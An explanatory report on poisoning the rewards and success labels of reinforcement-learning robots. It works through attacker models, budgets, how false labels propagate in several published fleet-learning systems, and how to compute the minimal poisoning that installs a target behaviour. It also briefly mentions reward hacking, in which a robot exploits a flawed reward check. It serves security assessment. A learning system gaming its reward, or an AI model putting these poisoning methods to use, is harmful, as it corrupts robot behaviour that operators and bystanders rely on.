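# Reward and success-signal poisoning in robots that learn by reinforcement

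## What reward poisoning is and how robots learn from rewards

Reward poisoning is an attack on a machine that learns by trial and error. After it acts, the machine receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone who can falsify that number can change the behaviour without altering the machine's program or motors. The attack matters for robots because some now keep learning after they leave the laboratory. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes fleets of up to 96 robots that update one shared policy from what they experience at work.

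### Learning from rewards

Engineers call this training method reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning which action to take in which state to maximise a cumulative numerical reward. The learner tries actions with only the reward to guide it, and nobody shows it the correct one.

Suppose a robot arm moves bottles from a crate to a shop shelf. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the bottle and the arm are and whether the gripper is closed. A real robot has to work this out using only camera images and joint readings, but the theory of reward poisoning mostly ignores that complication. An action is what the robot does next, such as closing the gripper. A transition is the resulting change in state, such as the bottle rising with the gripper or slipping out of it. An episode is one whole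 attempt, which ends with the bottle on the shelf, on the floor, or still in the crate when time runs out. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. The reward in this example is 1 for a bottle standing on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

Closing the gripper earns nothing by itself, yet no bottle reaches the shelf without it. The action value, written Q, accounts for this. It is the total future reward that the robot can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts well from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that lies two steps away counts as 0.81. Action values obey the Bellman equation:

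Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, R the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and E an average over the possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. A robot with the correct Q values needs nothing else to choose its actions, since it can pick the one with the highest Q value in each state.

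Suppose the arm holds a bottle in front of the shelf. It can set the bottle down carefully, which works 80% of the time, or toss it, which works 30% of the time. Either action ends the episode, so their values are 0.8 and 0.3. If grasping always succeeds, the grasp one step earlier is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Now suppose an attacker wants the robot to toss bottles. The value gap, the difference in value between the best action and the one the attacker wants, is 0.5. The attacker can overcome it by turning failures into successes in slightly more than half of all tosses, because 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If the attacker makes every toss count as a success, tossing is worth 1 and the value of the grasp before it rises to 0.9, because the equation carries false rewards back to the steps that lead to them.

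### One bit per attempt

Robots can learn without receiving a reward at every step. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fleet of 16 two-armed robots using only success labels, which were 1 if an episode ended in success and 0 otherwise. The eight tasks included brewing tea and mixing cocktails, which typically take three to five minutes. The learner therefore received one label for several minutes of movement and had to work out which movements contributed to the result. A learner does this over many attempts by spreading the final label back over earlier actions, much as the grasp above got its value from the placing.

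A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If attempts succeed with probability p, the information in each label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, work this out for several success rates. It comes to a full bit at 50% and about 0.54 bits at one success in eight, or seven in eight. At the average success rate of 95% that the robots of Wang and colleagues eventually reached, the formula gives about 0.29 bits. (Zhu and colleagues trained language models on programming and mathematics, but the arithmetic holds for any reward of 0 or 1.)

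Because the robot receives so little reward information, a false label has a large effect, especially while real successes are rare. In the training method that Zhu and colleagues use, the learner makes eight attempts at a task and scores each against the average of the other seven. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the method discards the group. But if one of those failures is mislabelled as a success, that attempt scores +1 and the other seven score −1/7 each. The method then keeps the group and pushes the policy towards whatever happened in the mislabelled attempt. One such label will probably have little lasting effect among thousands of correct ones, but many false labels that all favour the same behaviour will change what the policy learns.

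### Learning from stored and from new experience

In offline learning, developers train the robot's policy on a fixed dataset. In online learning, the policy helps produce new data while it is being trained. Wang and colleagues combined the two. They first trained a policy on stored attempts and deployed it to a fleet of robots. They then trained it further on a mix of the fleet's new attempts and the old ones, and sent the updated policy back to the robots.

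*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out that attacking a stored dataset is easier in one respect, because the attacker can see all the data at once and choose the best places to change. An online attacker must decide on each change as the reward comes in. However, early success online gives the attacker more opportunities, because a robot that has begun to toss bottles tosses more of them, and each toss can be falsely labeled.

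### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning is a change to the learning signal that alters the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues write it as a small addition: the environment produces a reward r, the attacker adds δ, and the learner receives r + δ. Their main example of a learner uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each action:

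new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The update includes δ, so its effect remains in the table after the attack ends. With α = 0.1, one toss labelled "success" raises the estimate for tossing from 0.3 to 0.37. Twelve in a row raise it just past 0.8, after which the robot prefers to toss. If the false labels then stop, an online learner keeps tossing, collects failures that are labelled correctly, and slowly unlearns the habit, but a policy trained offline on the same false labels gets no such correction.

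Fooling a trained policy at run time, for example with a sticker that makes the camera misread a bottle, differs from reward poisoning because it leaves the policy unchanged. In reward hacking, there is no attacker. The robot learns to exploit a flaw in a reward designed in good faith, such as a camera check that counts a bottle held in front of the shelf as a bottle on it.

### What an attacker can change, want and know

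An attacker can alter a learning robot's reward or label, the transition, or the executed action. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on training from human preferences, uses much the same division in its review of earlier work. In the shop, an attacker with access to the computer can teach the robot to toss bottles by changing the label of a smashed bottle from 0 to 1. A bystander can teach it the same thing by catching tossed bottles and standing them on the shelf. The bystander changes the transition, which misleads the robot about where a toss leads. Every label is still correct, because the bottles really are on the shelf.

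To alter the executed action, an attacker swaps the command between the policy and the motors, so the learner credits one action with the results of another. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attack that combines this with false rewards. Whenever the learner picks an action other than the one the attacker wants, the attacker executes the desired action instead and also changes the reward, keeping it between 0 and 1. Because every reward stays within the legitimate range, a filter for impossible values would not detect the false ones.

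*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks differently. It groups altered transitions with altered observations and adds attacks on the model's parameters. It also finds that most published attacks target states and observations, with fewer aimed at rewards or actions, so there is less evidence on reward poisoning than the size of the wider literature suggests.

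Attackers also differ in their aims. One may want the robot to learn a target policy, which is a behaviour the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that moves along a row of five positions, losing 0.1 for each move and gaining 1 at the right-hand end. Their attacker wants it to keep bumping into the wall whenever it is at the far left. Often the attacker cares about behaviour in only a few states. A cruder aim is general failure. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies an attacker who wants the best policy that emerges from training to perform as badly as possible, no matter how it fails. A third kind of attacker plants a trojan, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. General failure is the easiest of these for an operator to notice because the success rate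 drops, whereas a robot that misbehaves in two situations out of a thousand can still have a respectable average.

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm. The one in Zhang and colleagues also sees the learner's current table of action values at every step, and the only thing it doesn't know is how future chance events will turn out. A black-box attacker knows neither the task nor the algorithm. The one in Xu and colleagues knows which states and actions are possible and sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but cannot store and study the history.

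*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes complete knowledge of a deployed policy as an impractical assumption. But in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) let a black-box attacker first estimate the task and then proceed as a white-box attacker would. They support this approach with experiments, not a proof. The white-box calculation is the cautious one for judging a robot's exposure, because extra knowledge never raises the budget an attacker needs. A robot that is safe from the best-informed attacker is therefore safe from the others too.

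### Three ways to measure a budget

The attack budget is how much the attacker may change. Researchers measure it in three ways, and results under one measure do not carry over to another.

- **Per step.** No single reward may change by more than a fixed amount Δ, so |δ| ≤ Δ at every step. Zhang and colleagues use this limit.
- **In total.** Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the absolute size of all changes over all steps and episodes. They also ask how this sum grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the cost is sublinear, and the cost per episode falls towards zero.
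- **As a share of the data.** *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) lets the attacker corrupt the reward in a fraction ε of time steps.

Some papers set two limits at once. Xu and colleagues cap the change to the reward at any one step and count the steps the attacker alters. Dividing that count by the total number of training steps gives the share altered. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits both the change per step and the total change.

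The measures can give conflicting results. For example, a robot might receive a progress score between 0 and 1 after each of 1,000 steps, and an attacker could alter those scores in two ways.

| | A few large changes | Many small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards changed | 20, by 1.0 each | 400, by 0.1 each |
| Largest change per step | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total change | 20 | 40 |
| Share of rewards changed | 2% | 40% |

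Each of the 400 small changes is a tenth the size of each of the 20 large ones, but together they add up to twice as much and affect twenty times as many rewards. If each small change were 0.04 instead of 0.1, their total would fall to 16, below the large changes' total of 20, but they would still affect twenty times as many rewards. Whether an attack counts as small also depends on the protection it has to get past. A filter that rejects sudden jumps in the score would stop the 20 large changes and pass the 400 small ones. An audit that rechecks 50 rewards picked at random would almost certainly include some of the 400 small changes, but would miss all 20 large ones about 36% of the time.

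Success labels simplify the comparison. Each label is either 0 or 1, so every false label is a change of exactly 1. The per-step measure is therefore the same for every attack, and the total is the number of flipped labels. The share is still informative if its denominator is stated. For example, five false labels in 100 attempts of 200 steps each are 5% of the labels but 0.025% of the time steps.

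## Finding out where a robot's success signal comes from and who can alter it

The harm a false label does depends on how the learner uses it. Some systems copy the movements of any attempt labeled 1, while others use the label to revise the estimated value of everything the robot did in the preceding minutes. To judge a robot's exposure, an assessor has to find out who or what issues the label, where it is stored, which calculation uses it, and which robots receive the result. Four published systems show how much these answers can differ. Their developers tested them with honest labels, so the effects of false labels described below are inferences from how each system works.

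### A label that decides what to copy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) presents a method called Collective Experience Learning. The robots start with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections, then learn from their own attempts. During this second stage, operators only reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. On one of the five tasks, packing a phone and its accessories into a box and closing the lid, training with 96 robots raised success from 95 of 120 test attempts (79.2%) to 118 (98.3%). The two test robots had contributed no training data, so the improvement carried over to other robots of the same model. A learned mistake would probably carry over too.

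Suppose a robot leaves the lid crooked and the operator marks the attempt as a success. The robot's workstation keeps the recording until the label arrives, then sends both to the cloud as one record. Because the label is 1, the recording goes into a buffer of successful attempts, and the policy trains to reproduce the robot's movements. Most of those movements are worth copying, since the robot packed everything correctly until it reached the lid, but the policy also trains on the harmful last few seconds, when the robot left the lid crooked.

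By the paper's figures, the buffer holds roughly 2,400 phone-packing attempts across the fleet, so new successes would push out the false one after about two hours. The false success still affects the policy until later training overwrites that effect.

However, the system does not sample the buffer evenly, because failures steer the sampling. When an operator marks a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It compares the camera images and joint positions with those in the buffer, finds the ten successful attempts with the most similar stretches, and trains more often on those stretches. Each one-second piece of movement has a sampling weight, which changes after every search:

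new weight = 0.88 × old weight + share of the piece inside a retrieved stretch

A new piece of training data starts with a weight of 0.5. Its weight rises to 1.44 if a search retrieves all of it, while the weight of a piece of the same age falls to 0.44 if the search retrieves none of it. The policy trains on the retrieved piece 3.3 times as often. When the researchers switched off the search in a test with 16 robots, success at phone packing fell from 86.7% to 64.2%.

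This search could give a false success more influence over training. A crooked lid marked as a success looks much like the crooked lids that operators correctly mark as failures. For each of those failures, the search is therefore likely to retrieve the mislabelled recording as an example of how to do better, and raise its weight. An operator could test for this by adding one mislabelled recording to a copy of the buffer and tracking its weight.

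A false failure does much less harm. If the operator marks a failure when the lid is on properly, the system loses one good example to copy, but it doesn't learn to avoid those movements. It also uses the final seconds as a search query, which mostly adds weight to other examples of well-closed lids. Only a long series of false failures, all directed at one way of closing the lid, would do real damage, by leaving the buffer with no examples of that method.

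Success rates alone would not reveal either kind of error. With eight robots instead of 96, training on honest labels lowered success at phone packing from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most attempts and others failed in most. A station with odd results may simply have a badly calibrated robot.

### A label that travels backwards

Wang and colleagues published their fleet-learning system in May 2026. Four of the 16 robots shared four grocery-restocking tasks, and three robots worked on each of the four longer tasks. The fleet's 95% average combines the success rate on the grocery tasks with average step scores on the longer tasks, where a step done imperfectly or on a second try earned half a point.

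The system trains a critic, a neural network that estimates action values. It then adjusts the policy towards movements that the critic rates more highly, rather than simply copying successes. Suppose a robot making tea leaves one cup empty and the attempt still receives a 1. The error then spreads from that score to the critic's estimates, and through them to the policy.

1. The robot uploads the whole recording. In a profiled run, the median delay before the learner could use a new recording was 41 seconds.
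2. The learner draws about half of each training batch from new recordings and half from a stored collection of 652.5 hours. A four-hour run adds only about 60 hours, so even at the end of the run, a minute of new recording counts about eleven times as much as a stored minute.
3. The critic raises its estimate for the last second of movement. Later updates raise the second before that, and so on back through the attempt.
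4. The policy shifts towards the movements whose estimated value has risen. The server sends the new policy to all 16 robots every 50 training steps, with a median delay of 38 seconds.

The discount factor is 0.9999, so the reward shrinks by only 0.01% for each time step it is carried back. The robots take 30 steps a second, so a three-minute attempt has 5,400 steps. If no correct label contradicts it, the false reward can therefore add up to 0.9999^5400, or about 0.58, to the estimated value of the robot's first movement. In practice, one false label among many correct ones shifts the estimate far less.

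The two median delays add up to about 80 seconds, not counting the training time between them. An end-of-day review of labels would come too late to keep a false one out of the policy, and deleting the recording afterwards wouldn't undo the updates already made to the critic and the policy. The error may also affect other tasks, since all eight share one policy. The policy takes the task instruction as part of its input, which should limit the spread, but Wang and colleagues did not measure by how much.

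A false failure also does more harm here than in Collective Experience Learning. If the robot serves the tea correctly but the attempt receives a 0, the critic lowers its estimate for the correct movements. The method deliberately learns from failures, which make up about a third of its stored hours.

False successes probably still have a stronger effect than false failures. The system values a situation by taking a high percentile of its estimates for the recorded actions. During online learning, this starts at the 90th percentile and moves down when the estimates are uncertain. A minority of recorded actions with inflated values can therefore raise the value of the whole situation, while a minority with deflated values hardly changes it. The developers have good reason to keep this design, because it preserves rare but real successes and raised the average score on the long tasks to 0.91,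 compared with 0.78 for a simpler method.

### A label that tags recorded movements

The American company Physical Intelligence trains in separate rounds. In the system that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe, robots make several hundred attempts, people label them, and the company then retrains the policy. The label sets a reward for every time step:

- −1 for each step before the end
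- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- −C at the end of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant

A network named the value function learns to predict the total from any moment onwards. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. The system then calculates the advantage of each recorded action, which shows whether things went better or worse than expected over the following steps:

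advantage = rewards over the next N steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

If an action's advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the system tags the action "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it tags it "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all the recorded actions with their tags. During deployment, the policy is given the positive tag, so the robot favours movements like those tagged positive in training.

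Suppose a robot is meant to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, but it folds the shirt with the collar facing down and the person labelling the attempt marks it as a success. The false label removes the penalty C from the target at every step of the attempt. If the attempt lasts 200 seconds at 50 steps a second, one label changes up to 10,000 training targets. The value function then rates collar-down folds more highly wherever they occur, and similar movements in other, correctly labelled attempts may also gain a positive tag. A false failure label adds the penalty at every step, so good movements may receive a negative tag.

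Neither error affects the robots until the next round of training, which leaves time to review the labels. Each round retrains the original pre-trained model on all the data collected for the task so far, so a false label affects every round until someone removes it. Retraining without the label removes its direct effect, although later recordings may still show habits the robot learned from it.

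In one experiment, Amin and colleagues used success labels, with no added demonstrations or corrections, to retrain a policy that often folded a shirt incorrectly from a particular starting position. They counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and collected two rounds of 600 attempts. The final policy succeeded 97% of the time. The experiment used one orange T-shirt, always laid out the same way, and nobody tampered with the labels. But someone who controlled the labels could presumably use the same process to teach the robot a bad fold, provided it already produced that fold now and then.

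In some attempts, a person corrects the robot by taking over by remote control. The system always tags these movements as positive because it assumes that the experts make good corrections. Anyone who can use the remote control can therefore teach the robot movements directly, even in an attempt that is correctly labeled a failure.

*Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to learn from a robot's ordinary, unassisted work. Its critic tags the movements it rates in the top 40% as good and those in the bottom 40% as bad, and leaves the rest untagged. After training, the policy proposes several movements, and the robot carries out the one to which the critic gives the highest estimated value. A false label that distorts the critic can therefore change both which movements the policy learns and which of its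 proposals the robot carries out.

### A label that comes from a camera

An image classifier can replace the person who labels attempts. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built one for each task in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, was still a standard baseline in September 2026, when *ReF-HIL* (2026) tested a newer method against it. To make a classifier, a person spends around five minutes steering the robot through the task and collecting about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. During the robot's training, the classifier processes the camera images and gives a reward of 1 when the task appears complete. It was right more than 95% of the time on test images, but a classifier with that average can still be wrong every time in a particular scene.

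Suppose the robot must push a memory card into a computer's motherboard, and the classifier accepts a card that is only partly in. The system stores the final movement with a reward of 1. Half of each training batch comes from the robot's own experience, which now includes this movement, and half comes from human demonstrations and corrections. The critic raises the value of the final push and then of the movements before it, much as in the system of Wang and colleagues. The error stays within one task because each policy learns only one task and there is no fleet of robots for it to spread to.

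A classifier that mistakes a half-inserted card for a finished job will probably repeat the error whenever the same view appears, whereas a person who presses the wrong button makes one false label. As the policy learns to produce that view, the false rewards become more frequent without any further action by an attacker. The classifier can also fail to recognise a properly inserted card, which teaches the robot that a correct push earns no reward. If it rejects every correct insertion, the robot has no reward to learn from.

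The trace should also include the images used to train the classifier, because anyone who can mislabel them can influence every later reward without going near the robot again. Luo and colleagues collected more images when needed to correct false successes and false failures, so the training set may change after its first version.

They also warn of a distortion that can occur even when every success label is correct. If people repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task for the robot, the critic overestimates the value of what came before, and training can become unstable.

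More recent systems replace the classifier with general-purpose AI models. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents ROBO-COP, which selects its own training material without manual labels. It learns by imitation rather than reinforcement, but it depends on success judgements in the same way. The system divides each attempt into short skills, such as picking up a cup. One AI judge reads the robot's program and text output, and another looks at video frames. A skill becomes training material only if both judges accept it. In one example, the text judge accepted a grasp, but the video judge rejected it because the gripper had closed on empty air above the cup.

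Using two judges makes a single false success less likely to be accepted, and ROBO-COP also puts each new policy through a trial of several attempts. It adopts the policy only if the intended skills improve and earlier abilities remain intact. In simulation, the full system succeeded in 73.8% of test attempts, compared with 65.8% when it trained on a fixed schedule and skipped the trial. But the trial also relies partly on visual judgements, so a scene that misleads the video judge during the selection of training material may mislead it again during the trial.

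### Where robots were learning in late 2026

People still did much of the work around these robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators labelled every attempt, reset every scene and watched for safety problems. All 96 robots stood at one collection site, and learning stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. Amin and colleagues list labels, corrections and resets among the jobs their system left to people. In HIL-SERL, a classifier issued the rewards, but a person had to supply its training images and, for some tasks, reset the scene by hand. Wang and colleagues explain how a label becomes a reward and report that people stepped in when a robot needed correction, but they don't say who or what issued the labels during training.

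Of these systems, Physical Intelligence's, from 2025, is the closest to everyday use. Its robots made espresso for 13 hours without a break, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can work outside a laboratory, but they are not evidence that the robots kept learning from customers after the developers left.

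Wang and colleagues varied shelf layouts, clutter and store configurations, but their robots learned in four-hour experiments. None of this shows whether any company was using reinforcement learning to update robots in homes, shops or factories in late 2026. An assessor has to ask the fleet's operator whether it trains on recordings from customers' sites and who labels them.

### Who can reach the signal

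At a closed collection site, the people who can alter the signal are mostly employees. In a shop or a home, customers and passers-by can also move the objects the label depends on. The table lists the kinds of access that the four systems' designs imply.

| Person | What the person can alter | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who labels attempts | The label of any attempt at that station | *Learning from Fleet Experience*; Amin and colleagues |
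| Operator who resets the scene | The starting position, and so how likely the next attempt is to succeed | *Learning from Fleet Experience*; Amin and colleagues; some tasks in Luo and colleagues |
| Operator who corrects the robot by remote control | The recorded movements, and often the outcome | Amin and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
| Customer | The scene, and also the label if the company turns ratings or complaints into labels | A fleet at customers' sites; none of the four systems describes labels from customers |
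| Bystander | The final scene, and so the label from a camera or from a person who looks only at the result | Any system in a public space, especially one with a camera classifier |
| Person who prepares the classifier | The example images, and so many later labels | Luo and colleagues |
| Insider with access to logs | Labels and recordings of past attempts, possibly from many robots | All four, if the insider can write to the stored data |

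A bystander has less influence if the person labelling the attempt has watched all of it. In the phone-packing tests, an attempt failed if the robot skipped a step, did the steps in the wrong order or made no progress for more than eight seconds. A bystander who straightened the lid at the end could have got such an attempt labelled a success only if the labeller had looked at just the finished box.

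The operators in Collective Experience Learning both label attempts and reset the scene. One dishonest operator could therefore arrange an easy start for the behaviour they wanted and then approve the result. The system marks each record with the attempt and the computer process that produced it, mainly to recover from crashes. An investigator could use these marks to trace a suspicious label to a station, but would need to know who was working there at the time.

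An insider's influence depends on which copy of the data the learner reads. In Collective Experience Learning, training uses recordings held in memory. The system also saves them to an archive after every eight attempts, but reads the archive only when a training process restarts. Changes to archived labels would have no effect until then, which could be hours later.

Wang and colleagues' learner downloads recordings from shared storage and works with numbered versions of the dataset. These versions could help an investigator work out which recordings were available at a given time, if the insider could not alter the versions too.

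Most of the stored data in that system has no individual success labels. The system counts all human demonstrations as successes, and all recordings in which people deliberately explored failures as unsuccessful. These two categories make up 524.5 of the 652.5 stored hours, or about 80%. An insider who moved recordings from one category to the other would change their reward without editing any labels. An audit that compares individual labels with the video should therefore also check how the system sorts its recordings.

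## Calculating what it costs to poison a stored dataset

An insider who can edit stored rewards doesn't have to guess how many to change. For a simple learner, the smallest change that works is the solution to an optimisation problem. An assessor can solve the same problem to find out how much tampering a dataset can withstand. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, worked out how to do this. ("Batch" learning is another name for offline learning.)

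### The smallest change that works

The learner starts with a log of T records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂ by counting where each action led, and the rewards R̂ by averaging the recorded rewards for each action in each state. It then solves the Bellman equation with these estimates and adopts the best action in every state.

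The attacker knows the log and the learning method, and can rewrite any reward but nothing else. Given a target policy π†, the attacker looks for rewards r that are as close as possible to the original rewards r⁰ but make π† the best policy:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ so that, for every state s and action a,

- R̂(s, a) = average of r over all records of action a in state s
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′))
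- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε whenever a is not the target action

The middle line is the Bellman equation with the target action in place of the best action. The last line makes this substitution valid by requiring the target action to be better than every other action by a margin ε, which rules out ties. All three conditions are linear, so the problem is convex. Any solution that no small adjustment can improve is therefore the best overall, and standard software can find it.

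The double bars stand for the size of the change, and the attacker chooses how to measure it by picking a number α. With α = 1, it is the total change, and with α = ∞, it is the largest single change. Ma and colleagues mostly use α = 2, which gives the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This report calls that the Euclidean cost.

If the attacker can set rewards freely, a solution always exists. The attacker can give the target action a value of ε in every state and all other actions a value of 0. By the Bellman equation, the rewards that produce these values are (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for the others. Negative rewards would stand out in a log of zeros and ones. If the task never ends, the attacker can remove them by adding γε to every reward, which doesn't change which action is best. The rewards become ε and 0, so with ε = 1 the poisoned log contains only ones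 and zeros.

An assessor can estimate the cost before solving the full problem. Let Δ be the largest value gap in any state, plus ε, and let n be the number of records of the least-tried action in any state. Ma and colleagues prove that

½(1 − γ) · Δ · n^(1/α) ≤ smallest cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · Δ · T^(1/α)

The lower bound holds because the attacker has to close a gap of Δ between two values, so one of them must change by at least Δ/2. Changing the reward by some amount at every step changes a value by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, so at least one reward must change by (1 − γ)Δ/2 or more. With α = ∞, the attack is therefore impossible if no single reward can change by that much.

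The upper bound is the cost of a simple attack that always works. It raises the value of every target action by Δ/2 and lowers all the others by the same amount.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose a robot is in one of two places and at every step either stays or moves to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The log contains four records, one for each action in each place.

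Staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Moving earns nothing at first, but the robot can stay put afterward, so moving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The attacker wants the robot to move at every step, with moving worth at least 1 more than staying.

The two places are equally valuable, so the difference in value between moving and staying equals the difference between their rewards. The attacker has to change that difference from −1 to +1 in both places. The smallest change that does this, by the Euclidean measure, is to raise both rewards for moving by 1 and lower both rewards for staying by 1.

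| | Original reward | Original value | Poisoned reward | Poisoned value | Shaped reward | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | −1 | −1 |

The four changes of size 1 have a Euclidean cost of √4 = 2. Half of this is due to the margin. If moving only had to be very slightly better than staying, changes of just over 0.5 would be enough, and the cost would be just over 1.

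With Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, n = 1 and T = 4, the lower bound is ½ × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.1 and the upper bound is ½ × 1.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.8. The true cost of 2 lies between them, but the range is wide and widens further as the discount factor approaches 1. The ratio (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is 19 here and would be 19,999 at the discount factor of 0.9999 that Wang and colleagues use for their fleet. The bounds are therefore of little use for robots that plan over thousands of steps, and an assessor needs to solve the full problem.

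A longer log forces the attacker to make a larger change by some measures but not others. With 100 records of each action in each place instead of one, the total change rises from 4 to 400 and the Euclidean norm of the changes from 2 to 20, but the largest single change is still 1.

### The same amount of change without harm

Developers also change rewards for good reasons. In reward shaping, they add small bonuses that guide the learner, such as one for bringing the bottle closer to the shelf. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that one kind of bonus never changes the best policy. The developer assigns a number φ, called a potential, to every state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. The best policy stays the same because the robot loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Without further knowledge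 of the task, no other kind of added bonus comes with this guarantee. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to other kinds of bonuses.

The last two columns of the table show the two-state example after Ma and colleagues apply shaping. They give both states a potential of 10, so every reward changes by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. All the values fall by 10, and staying is still worth 1 more than moving.

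The shaping and the attack both change all four rewards by 1, so they are the same size under every measure. A check based only on size can't tell them apart. An assessor who finds altered rewards should therefore compute the best policy with and without the changes.

### Mazes and a simulated vehicle

Ma and colleagues also tested the attack on larger tasks. In one maze, the learner received a reward of −1 for stepping on a white cell, −10 for a grey cell and 2 for reaching the goal. The attacker wanted it to take a shorter route through two grey cells, which earned less total reward. The attack worked by changing the rewards by a Euclidean distance of 2.64, compared with a Euclidean norm of 21.61 for the original rewards.

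When the attacker minimised the total change instead, altering a single reward was enough. In this maze the learner stays at the goal after reaching it and normally earns nothing more. The attacker raised the reward for one action there by 3.27. The learner could then collect that reward repeatedly, which made it worth crossing the grey cells to arrive sooner. An attacker can't do this if a robot's attempts end when it receives the success label, but might be able to if the log keeps recording rewards after the task is done.

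In another maze, every step carried a penalty of 1, and the learner preferred a nearby goal with a reward of 1 to a more distant goal with a reward of 2. The changes needed to send it to the distant goal measured 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. The attacker altered 12 of the 124 rewards to minimise the total change.

The simulated vehicle used the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering. Its reward fell with the squares of its distance from a target point, its speed and the force it applied. The learner fitted a formula of this kind to 400 records of random driving and calculated the best steering policy from it. With unaltered rewards, the vehicle drove to the target point and stopped. With poisoned rewards, it stopped close to a different point, one unit to the side.

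The attack on the vehicle changed the rewards by 0.73, on a measure that puts the size of the original rewards at 112.94. Spread evenly, this change would have moved each reward by about 0.04, while a typical reward was about 5.6 in size. A version of the attack that minimised the total change altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. Such small changes may be enough because the learner fits a single formula to all the records, so a few false rewards can shift its policy everywhere. But the formula also restricts the attacker, who can only teach policies that are optimal for some reward of the same form.

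### Success labels and rarely tried actions

An attack on success labels is measured by how many labels the attacker must flip, which depends on how often the robot has tried each option. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes through a building. In its log, 950 of 1,000 runs on route A succeeded (95%), as did 80 of 100 runs on route B (80%). A learner that compares the success rates chooses A.

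An attacker who prefers B can relabel failures on B as successes. Fifteen false labels produce a tie at 95%, and a sixteenth raises B to 96%, so the attacker needs to change 16 of the 1,100 labels, or about 1.5%. If the robot had tried B 1,000 times with the same 80% success rate, the attacker would need 151 false labels out of 2,000, or about 7.6%. The gap is 15 percentage points in both cases, but each false label moves an average over 1,000 runs only a tenth as far as an average over 100.

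In general, the attacker needs the smallest whole number greater than

runs of the altered option × difference in success rate

The total size of the log doesn't appear in this formula, so 16 false labels on B would still be enough if the log held a million runs on A at the same success rate.

The attacker can also relabel successes on A as failures, which would take 151 labels in the original log. But if the better route had few runs, with 95 successes in 100 runs on A and 800 in 1,000 on B, 16 false failures on A would be enough to make B look better. An assessor should therefore look for important choices in which either option has few records. The lower bound of Ma and colleagues reflects the same weakness, since it depends on n, the number of records of the least-tried action.

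Many offline learners are deliberately pessimistic about rarely tried actions, which changes the number of labels an attacker must flip. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner that subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the reward of an action with n records. If the penalty is exactly 1/√n, route A in the original log scores 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. Route B can reach only 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, even if every run is labelled a success. The attacker would have to flip all 20 failures on B and 19 successes on A, for a total of 39 false labels instead of 16.

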